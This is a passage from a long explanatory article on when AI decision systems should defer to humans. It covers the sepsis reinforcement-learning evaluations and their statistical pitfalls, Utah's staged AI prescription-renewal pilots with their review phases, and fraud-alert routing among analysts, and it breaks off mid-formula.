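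Patients in the AI Clinician's test records received about the suggested vasopressor dose 58% of the time and about the suggested fluid dose 36% of the time, by a fairly strict definition of closeness. Both doses can therefore have matched at most 36% of the time, so 30% is not an overly pessimistic assumption.

Komorowski and colleagues knew of the problem and used two standard remedies. They divided by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which keeps the estimate within the possible range but adds some bias. They also softened the policy so that it took the suggested action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions, so no patient had a weight of exactly zero. But if doctors were equally likely to choose either dose, a mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, so the few patients with the fewest mismatches dominate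 the result.

A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². It equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and falls to about 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight. They trained their own sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom only 25 on average had nonzero weight. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole group. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

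Larger databases have not removed the difficulty. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated reinforcement learning for drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. In one analysis, the 44,894 patients under evaluation had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, far below the 10% minimum commonly used as a rule of thumb.

### Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded

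Even with plenty of matching patients, the estimate would be wrong if doctors had acted on something that affected survival but was missing from the data. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example from fluid treatment. Hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid a body loses, so an AI may recommend more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

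A toy example in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) shows how this can make a worse policy look better. Two equally common kinds of patient look identical in the records. The first kind gains 2 points if treated and nothing if untreated. The second gains 1 point if untreated and nothing if treated. Doctors can partly tell them apart, and treat 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second.

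The doctors' average is 1.2 points, and treating everyone would average 1.0. But 80% of the patients doctors treated were of the first kind, so treated patients in the records average 1.6. An analyst who takes 1.6 as the average for treating everyone will wrongly conclude that it beats the doctors' decisions, and a larger database would only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

In sepsis, the sickest patients get the most drugs and die most often, so treatment looks harmful whenever severity is measured incompletely. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Hardly any such patients had gone untreated, so the program's data included bad outcomes after aggressive treatment but almost no evidence about the alternative.

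Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed something similar in the AI Clinician's published results, where a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the AI's score never reflects hard cases. If a doctor treats a very sick patient aggressively and the patient dies, the death counts against the doctor but barely affects the score of an AI that would have treated the patient differently.

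In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug score was misleading, since it counts only patients healthy enough to have received no drugs. They said their own policy did not have this advantage because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answers the charge that the AI had simply learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted patients were typical, which would require examining the weights.

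The reply also reported a check of the patient model, in which simulated patients under the doctors' policy died at a rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what doctors did, but weak evidence about doses that doctors seldom chose. Doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. Even 5% provides very little data for judging a sequence of ten decisions.

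Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the system and shown a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because they used a different model, hourly steps and only the 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and because one patient's case shows little about a policy. Komorowski and colleagues, however, described their own system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

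### Small modelling choices, different advice

The system's advice depends heavily on how its designers group patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues clustered the same data into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point. The later runs recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Two hospitals using the same method and records could therefore end up with systems that usually recommend different treatments.

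The length of each time step also matters. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step. The averaged record then shows normal blood pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

The AI Clinician's other evidence, that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched its suggestions, has a simpler explanation. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between doctors' doses and those recommended by their own policy, and got the same U-shaped curve. They also got a U-shaped curve for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody. Most recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation are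 mostly those who received a lot of drugs, and those are the sickest patients. Three of the AI Clinician's makers, including Komorowski, coauthored this critique, which came out five months before the AI Clinician paper.

### Copying doctors where data are thin

One response is to change treatment only where the records contain enough data to support a change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) starts from the existing policy, which here is doctors' current practice, and sets a minimum number of observations. If an action has occurred in a state fewer times than that, the new policy uses it in that state at exactly the same rate as doctors did. The method optimises the choice among the other actions.

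Suppose doctors faced a certain state 100 times, and gave dose A 60 times, dose B 36 times and dose C 4 times. With a minimum of 10 records, the new policy still gives C 4% of the time, however good or bad C looks, and moves the other 96% to whichever of A and B did better. In a state with very few records, every dose falls below the minimum, so the policy gives each dose as often as doctors did, which in a hospital amounts to deferring to them.

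The paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a stated margin worse than the existing one. A higher minimum makes the margin smaller but leaves less room to improve. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used a minimum of 10 in its benchmark tests as the best compromise. It also describes a variant that drops rare actions if they look worse than the current estimate. The variant did better in experiments, but the safety proof covers only the stricter version. The proof assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so it doesn't cover cases with hidden confounding.

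### Deferring before the patient gets worse

The deferral rules in the earlier sections treat each case separately. That can go wrong when today's decision shapes tomorrow's patient, because a system may defer only once the patient is in trouble. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring one step later:

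defer when P( V_AI now < V_human now − *c* ) > *τ*

V_AI now and V_human now are the expected long-run results if the AI or the human, respectively, acts at this step. Both assume that the same deferral policy applies at every later step. The penalty for a deferral is *c*, and *τ* is how much risk of a worse result the designers will accept. The method estimates the probability by drawing many possible models of how patients change over time, all consistent with the data, and calculating the share in which deferring now is better.

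In one artificial test, a patient moves through eight states, and state 6 is bad. The AI makes poor choices in states 2, 3 and 4. These choices do no immediate harm but make state 6 more likely. The full method deferred in the earlier states, when a human could still prevent the problem, while a version based only on the immediate reward deferred in state 6.

Each row below has its own scale, and higher is better.

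| Test | AI alone | Expert policy alone | With deferral | Share of steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination beat both the AI and the expert policy in three of the tests, and in the first HIV case its lead over the expert policy was within the margin of error. No doctor took over in any test. The diabetes "clinician" was another learned algorithm, and the HIV experts were treatment policies drawn from guidelines or clinical collaborators. Joshi and colleagues did not test the method on sepsis.

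### Putting a bound on hidden confounding

No statistical test can show that the records contain every relevant fact, so Gao and Yin ask how bad the hidden confounding could be. They set a number Γ (gamma), the largest factor by which the doctors' true odds of giving a treatment may differ from the odds estimated from the records. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the toy example, the records suggest even odds of treatment, but the true odds are 4 to 1 for the first kind of patient and 1 to 4 for the second, so Γ is 4.

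The method then assumes the worst case within that limit. With Γ at 4, treating everyone might be worth as little as 1.0 point. The doctors' 1.2 needs no correction because it is the average outcome observed under their care. Since 1.0 is below 1.2, the system defers to the doctors.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, argue that Gao and Yin's approach can be unstable because it still relies on weights that may become very large for a few patients. They instead calculate the best and worst plausible outcomes for each of two treatments directly, and make deferral more likely the more the two ranges overlap. Their method did better than earlier ones on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

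Both methods deal with a single decision, so neither is ready yet for a patient who needs a new dose every four hours. Both also depend on a limit that must be set largely by medical judgement. If the limit is too low, the system acts with too much confidence, but a high enough limit makes the worst case for every treatment look bad, so the system defers every patient.

### Rules for obvious hazards

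Some doses are dangerous whatever the statistics suggest. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, a team that included Komorowski, wrote down four such hazards for the AI Clinician:

- no vasopressors and little or no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid
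- the maximum fluid dose for a patient with normal blood pressure who already shows signs of too much fluid

The researchers retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. Doctors had made such choices at 21,489 of 984,269 time points, or 2.2%. The original system would have made 20,079 hazardous choices and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

Even with the penalty, the program could still recommend a hazardous action if the expected reward was high enough, and nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remained. A hard limit would have blocked all of them, including a few that were right. Festor and colleagues mention patients with bleeding around the brain, whose doctors may raise blood pressure on purpose. Some of the untreated patients with low blood pressure were probably near the end of life. The four hazards might therefore work better as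 escalation triggers than as hard limits.

Festor and colleagues also reported that making the policy safer reduced its estimated value only slightly, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for doctors. If they kept the original scale, 99.5 means that almost no patients die and 0 means that half do. Neither is believable, so the small drop from 99.5 to 90 is poor evidence that the policy lost little. The counts of hazardous choices are more reliable because they don't depend on guesses about what would have happened to patients.

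### Why a policy that defers often is easier to test

When a system defers, the doctor decides, and the past records already show what doctors do. In the importance-sampling formula, the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so a deferred step multiplies the weight by 1 and no patient drops out. Only the steps at which the system acts need a match. With the same 30% agreement as before and ten steps per stay:

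| Steps at which the system acts | Patients who match at all of them | Matching admissions out of 17,083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 42 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 461 |
| 2 | 9% | 1,537 |
| 1 | 30% | 5,125 |

The evaluation is impossible when the system acts at ten steps but feasible when it acts at only two. Hidden confounding can also distort fewer steps, because it affects only those where the system acts. Like CoDoC's simulation, the evaluation assumes that doctors would treat deferred patients just as they treated everyone before.

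Frequent deferral makes it easier to show that a policy is not very harmful, but it also makes a benefit harder to detect, because a system can improve only the decisions it makes. Suppose that following the system at all ten steps would save 20 lives per 1,000 patients, spread evenly over the steps. Following it at only two steps would then save 4. With 1,537 matching patients and a death rate of 19%, the estimate has a margin of about 20 deaths per 1,000 either way. That margin is narrow enough to rule out a very large increase in deaths, but far too wide to confirm that the policy saves 4 lives per 1,000.

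The gains may also be uneven. Data are scarcest for unusual patients, so a cautious system defers those cases to doctors and acts on the common ones, where doctors have the most practice. Gottesman and colleagues accept this. They think old records can't reveal an excellent treatment that nobody has tried, but can help identify which existing treatments work best.

### The vasopressin study and where things stand

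The most prominent recent study has a much narrower aim than the AI Clinician. Doctors usually start septic-shock patients on one vasopressor, norepinephrine, and may add a second, vasopressin, but nobody has established when they should add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Each hour, the rule decides only whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

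The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% for doctors, and typically while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Importance sampling estimated that the rule would do better than the doctors. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate passes a set level, did worse than both the doctors and the learned rule.

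This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician, because there are two actions instead of 25, the test covered many hospitals, and the researchers looked for confounding in several ways. The result is still fragile. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both treatment and death by a ratio of about 1.46. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, and either could plausibly be linked that strongly. The rule also differs greatly from current practice. When the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also gave it, the starting hour matched only 14% of the time.

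Specialists read the study cautiously. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said it does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that how sick patients were when they started vasopressin mattered more than the exact timing.

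Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on patients, and they say randomised trials would be needed before bedside use. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is also still retrospective. It concludes that decision support is appropriate at this stage, but that stronger evidence is needed before any system acts unsupervised. A trial of vasopressin timing could well find no benefit. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the JAMA study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, although those trials did not test this rule for when to start the drug.

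## Prescription renewals in Utah: widening an AI's authority in stages

Since January 2026, Utah officials have been trying out an AI system from the company Doctronic that handles real patients' requests for prescription renewals. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the plan is to reduce the checking in stages if the results are good.

A renewal lets a patient stay on a medicine after the original prescription runs out. Clinicians often approve renewals without speaking to the patient, but the requests take a lot of their time, and nearly every county in Utah is short of primary-care doctors. A patient who uses Doctronic to request a renewal answers questions in an online chat and pays $4.

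The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials set a rule aside for one company for a limited time. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The state can end the arrangement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue.

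### What Doctronic may renew

The system can renew a medicine that a licensed clinician has prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. The agreement came with a list of 192 permitted drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

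Three checks come before any medical questions:

- An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
- The patient sends a photo of the bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
- The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed.

If either of the first two checks fails, the system turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support. This counts as a refusal rather than a deferral, because no doctor receives the case. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the system sends the case to a doctor.

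The chat then covers the medicine's purpose and effectiveness, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness, and any blood tests the drug requires. The system escalates a case if its complexity exceeds preset thresholds, if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a problem with the medicine. The agreement doesn't define those thresholds. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal, and they can also refer it to a doctor.

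Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. This is weak evidence for renewals, since an urgent-care patient describes a new complaint, whereas a renewal can go wrong because of a change the patient hasn't noticed.

### Three phases, and what the 250 counts

Legion Health, a second company in the sandbox, renews psychiatric medicines under a similar plan. The table compares its terms with those Doctronic signed.

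| Phase | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctors review every case before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients, no minimum agreement rate | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| 2. Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no minimum agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| 3. Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

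Published accounts disagree about whether Doctronic's first phase covers 250 patients or 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, give the figure in patients. *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a January note from the law firm Hooper Lundy, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* give it in prescriptions per drug class.

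The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely explains why the law firm's count differs from the text that the parties signed. Officials have since changed the rule, and the law firm's count fits the current version. The pilot could previously advance to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve every move to phase two.

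JD Supra's account also suggests that the AI works alone after the first 250 renewals, subject to sampling and audits. Under the signed terms, doctors still review every decision in phase two, but only after the prescription has reached the pharmacy. Sampling doesn't start until phase three.

Counting by group is an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 per drug, and a few common medicines would probably account for most of them. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original list, doctors will review 2,250 prescriptions in phase one, including 250 for the five anti-clotting drugs, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

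Patients have less protection in each later phase. A doctor who finds a mistake in phase two can phone the patient and have the system corrected, but the patient may have already taken the drug. In phase three, most mistakes will never reach a reviewer. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month and one of them was dangerous, a random sample of 5–10% would catch a dangerous renewal once every 10 to 20 months on average.

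### Legion's pass marks

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. These triggers are much more specific than Doctronic's "clinical complexity".

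Legion must also meet a required agreement rate, which is the share of the system's decisions that a reviewing doctor would also have made. The rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99% for the next 1,000, which allows at most nine.

The first gate would stop a poor system but is less reliable with a mediocre one. An AI that doctors would agree with 95% of the time in the long run has about a 0.5% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 13% at 97% agreement and about 44% at exactly 98%. A system with a true rate of 99% would still fail about 11% of the time. The second gate has four times as many cases and a higher pass mark, so it should catch most of the mediocre systems that get through the first, though only after their renewals have gone out.

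State officials say that moving to lighter monitoring usually depends on a numerical agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. Doctronic's signed agreement requires the company to report its agreement rate but sets no minimum, so officials have to judge how high is enough. Legion's terms are better in this respect because officials set the minimum before anyone knew the results.

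### Doctronic's results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately tricking the system, though officials thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

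In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations to be right.

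In 1,000 such cases, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the first doctor would object to about 65 of them. It would escalate the other 280, and the doctors would consider about 87 of those escalations unnecessary. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time, but a wrong renewal can hurt a patient once doctors stop checking each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

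On 22 October, the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data up to September that Doctronic had given the state. Patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed raised safety concerns, and in each of these both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were checking the company's results for the state.

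Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter at most, far below 72%. Both figures may be correct, because a request can fail before the AI makes a recommendation. The patient may give up or fail the identity check, or the drug may not be on the list. But the 72% is little help in estimating how many patients get their prescriptions renewed or how much work the system saves. For either estimate, the state would need to publish how many of the remaining requests went to a doctor, how many the system refused and how many patients abandoned.

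The total also limits how far the pilot could have advanced under the new rule. If only prescriptions the AI completed count towards a group's 250, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that human doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

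### How much does 97% agreement mean?

The 97% is higher than the 91% because it counts a renewal as agreement if either doctor agrees with the AI. The second opinion can therefore raise the score but never lower it. If two doctors each decided by tossing a coin, at least one would agree with the AI 75% of the time. If the measure required both doctors to agree with the AI, the score could not be above 91%.

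The first doctor disagreed with the AI in 9% of cases, and in two-thirds of those the second doctor sided with the AI. Many of these were probably close calls on which doctors differ. In the remaining 3% of cases, both doctors disagreed with the AI, which is more worrying. If each doctor objected to 9% of renewals and their objections were unrelated, both would object to only 0.8%. Unless the second doctors were simply following the first, some renewals probably had faults that doctors could recognise independently.

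The 13 flagged renewals also suggest that Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate, even on the generous count that requires only one of the two doctors to agree with the AI. If the reviewed renewals were those the AI completed, which numbered fewer than 600, both doctors disagreed with it on safety grounds in more than 2% of them.

A high agreement rate can also come from lenient review. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation before deciding may be too ready to accept it, like the mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the AI had missed them. A fairer test would have doctors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation. It would also measure how often two doctors agree, because without that figure nobody can tell whether 91% is good or bad.

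More fundamentally, a decision that matches a doctor's can still turn out badly for the patient. Doctors can approve a renewal that causes harm, or refuse one and leave the patient to suffer from going without the drug. The state's case for the pilot depends on this second kind of harm, since estimates attribute about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. To find out whether Doctronic reduces that harm, researchers would have to follow its patients and a comparable group who renew in the ordinary way, and compare their missed doses, hospital admissions and side effects.

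### No harm in 250 cases

Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. Suppose that each renewal has a chance *p* of causing harm and that 250 in a row cause none. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, comes from:

(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 1.2%, or about one harmful renewal in 84. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would harm about 120 people. Completing all 1,250 cases in phases one and two with no recorded harm would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or 24 people in 10,000. These limits assume that later cases resemble these and that somebody notices every harm. Doctronic has to report only the bad outcomes it knows about, and a patient who ends up in hospital three months later may never tell the company.

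Another problem with counting harms in phase one is that doctors have already stopped the renewals they thought unsafe, so a clean record is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. The best evidence from phase one about the AI alone is how often doctors had to stop it and how serious those cases were. Counting harms becomes much more useful in phase two, when the AI's mistakes can first reach patients unchecked.

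### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the pilot only after it went live.

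The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce rejected the board's call to halt the pilot. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued mainly that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department also attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and said the law had not required it to consult the board.

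The state argues well in its reply that patients were reasonably safe in April, but it doesn't answer the board's point about what a renewal is for. That point applies mainly to the later phases, when the AI sends prescriptions out before a doctor reviews them. The board also overstates how careful ordinary renewals are. Covering doctors often work through a queue of requests and have little time to check each patient's recent results. Nobody has measured how often those renewals go wrong, so neither side can show whether Doctronic is safer or more dangerous than current practice. The two sides have since moved closer to agreement, and the board now has a working group that comments on new pilots.

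### Rules can't use missing data

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. Surescripts records which medicines a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's note that the patient should stop a drug.

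Officials chose to have Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. The other options were to change nothing or to require one of the two before any renewal. Officials decided that a requirement would shut out too many people, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider.

The memo defends this choice by noting that others already renew medicines with limited information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. But such a refill is a stopgap, and the pharmacist can usually talk to the patient in person. The memo also concedes that past records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

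Its other main argument, that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, seems to conflict with the list itself. The list that the parties signed included metformin, several statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine. The memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and it includes thyroid tests among the results missing from a fill record.

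*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, an August commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, summarizes the problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). Leo Celi, one of the four researchers who wrote it, also worked on the AI Clinician.

Suppose that 1,000 people on metformin give the same reassuring answers, but 20 of them have failing kidneys without symptoms. The system can't distinguish those 20 from the rest, so it can either renew every prescription or escalate every case, which means 50 reviews for each patient at risk. It asks whether patients have had their blood tests, but confirming that a test was done doesn't reveal its result.

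Escalating the cases wouldn't help if the Doctronic doctor read only the same chat and fill record as the AI. That doctor would approve all 1,000 renewals, and the agreement rate would be 100%. So the agreement rate doesn't reveal the errors that most worry the pilot's critics, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't reveal them either.

One remedy is to escalate when a laboratory result is missing, which the memo proposes for three drugs that prevent clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel). The system would need current laboratory values before releasing a renewal, and would escalate if the patient reported any sign of bleeding, a new interacting drug or planned surgery. Patients would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. The memo also proposes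 that the AI stop renewing short courses of steroids.

These proposals are stricter than the general rule officials chose, and they fit the problem better. They also show why it is useful to be able to change an agreement during a pilot. The memo recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and officials have since taken it off the list, along with the headache drug butalbital.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

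In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. August AI will handle prescription renewals, Expect Fitness will provide assessments and exercises for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health's system will diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and other skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Nolla's system is the first in the state to issue initial prescriptions and has three stages of physician review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the new systems could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

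A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no doctor has already judged that the patient needs the drug. Utah has offset this by limiting first prescriptions to a condition and treatments for which mistakes are unlikely to be serious. Doctronic's pilot covers renewals, which are easier decisions, but includes some far more dangerous drugs. Good results in one would therefore be poor evidence for the other, and neither would justify letting an AI start patients on heart medicines.

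In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello warns of scope creep, where approving one use of AI in healthcare tends to lead quickly to far more use than anyone first intended. Utah's staged approach guards against this within each pilot, but each new pilot requires a separate decision about how much authority to give AI. Officials have strengthened the vetting, and new proposals will also have to pass review by outside evaluators.

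A draft state law, which officials posted on 24 November, would define the stages more sharply. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" would require a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, wouldn't count, so Doctronic's second and third phases would not qualify and could run only under a sandbox agreement. Review by a clinician with too little information to judge the case wouldn't count either. Even phase one could be in doubt for drugs that need a blood test if Doctronic's doctors see only what the AI has collected.

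## Bank fraud alerts: sharing cases among a limited number of reviewers

Doctors could review every early renewal in Utah because there were only a few hundred, but a large bank receives far too many account applications and payments for people to check them all. Typically, a model scores each one for signs of fraud, human analysts review alerts on the most suspicious, and the rest go through automatically. The bank then has to decide which alerts need a person and who should review each one.

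Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, has published several methods for dividing alerts among analysts, along with a dataset for testing them. The dataset builds on a million synthetic account applications, which a program generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1% of the synthetic applications are fraudulent.

In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained an alert model on the first three months of applications and set it to flag 5% of the honest ones. At that setting, it flagged 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. For every 100,000 applications, that means about 5,600 alerts, roughly 640 of them for fraud. The bank accepts the other 460 or so fraudulent applications without review, so no way of dividing the alerts among reviewers can catch them.

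### What a mistake costs

A bank that accepts a fraudulent application may lose money. If it refuses an honest one, it loses a customer, and the applicant may be left without a bank account or access to credit. Let *p* be the chance of fraud. Refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and accepting has an expected loss of *p* times the cost of a missed fraud. If the bank refuses whenever *p* is above a threshold *t*, the two losses must be equal at *t*, so:

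*λ* = cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fraud = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The alert model's threshold was 0.051, so *λ* is about 0.054 and one missed fraud counts as much as 19 false alarms. This ratio follows from the decision to flag 5% of honest applications. Nobody measured what either mistake costs a bank or an applicant. For payment fraud, the cost of a miss also depends on the size of the payment.

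Unequal costs can make the model's least certain cases the wrong ones to review. Suppose that a missed fraud costs £2,000 and a false alarm £100, and that reviewers have time for 100 of these 200 alerts:

| | 100 alerts, 50% fraud | 100 alerts, 4% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Model's cheapest action | Refuse all | Accept all |
| Model's mistakes | 50 false alarms | 4 missed frauds |
| Model's loss | £5,000 | £8,000 |
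| Reviewers' mistakes | 3 missed frauds, 10 false alarms | 1 missed fraud, 6 false alarms |
| Reviewers' loss | £7,000 | £2,600 |

The model's predictions are least certain for the alerts with a 50% chance of fraud. If reviewers take those, the total loss is £15,000, compared with £13,000 if the model handles every alert. If they take the other 100, the total loss is £7,600. Ranking alerts by the model's expected loss would also pick the right group here (£80 per alert against £50), but it would fail if reviewers were no better than the model on those alerts. The expected-loss rule avoids both errors because it is based on how much a reviewer would reduce the loss.

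### FiFAR's simulated analysts

To apply that rule, a bank needs to know how often each reviewer errs on each kind of case. Real records of this are expensive and confidential, so Alves and colleagues invented a team of 50 analysts. A program takes the true answer for each application and flips it with a probability that depends on the analyst and the case:

P(analyst refuses an honest application) = σ(β₀ − α*s*)

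P(analyst accepts a fraudulent one) = σ(β₁ + α*s*)

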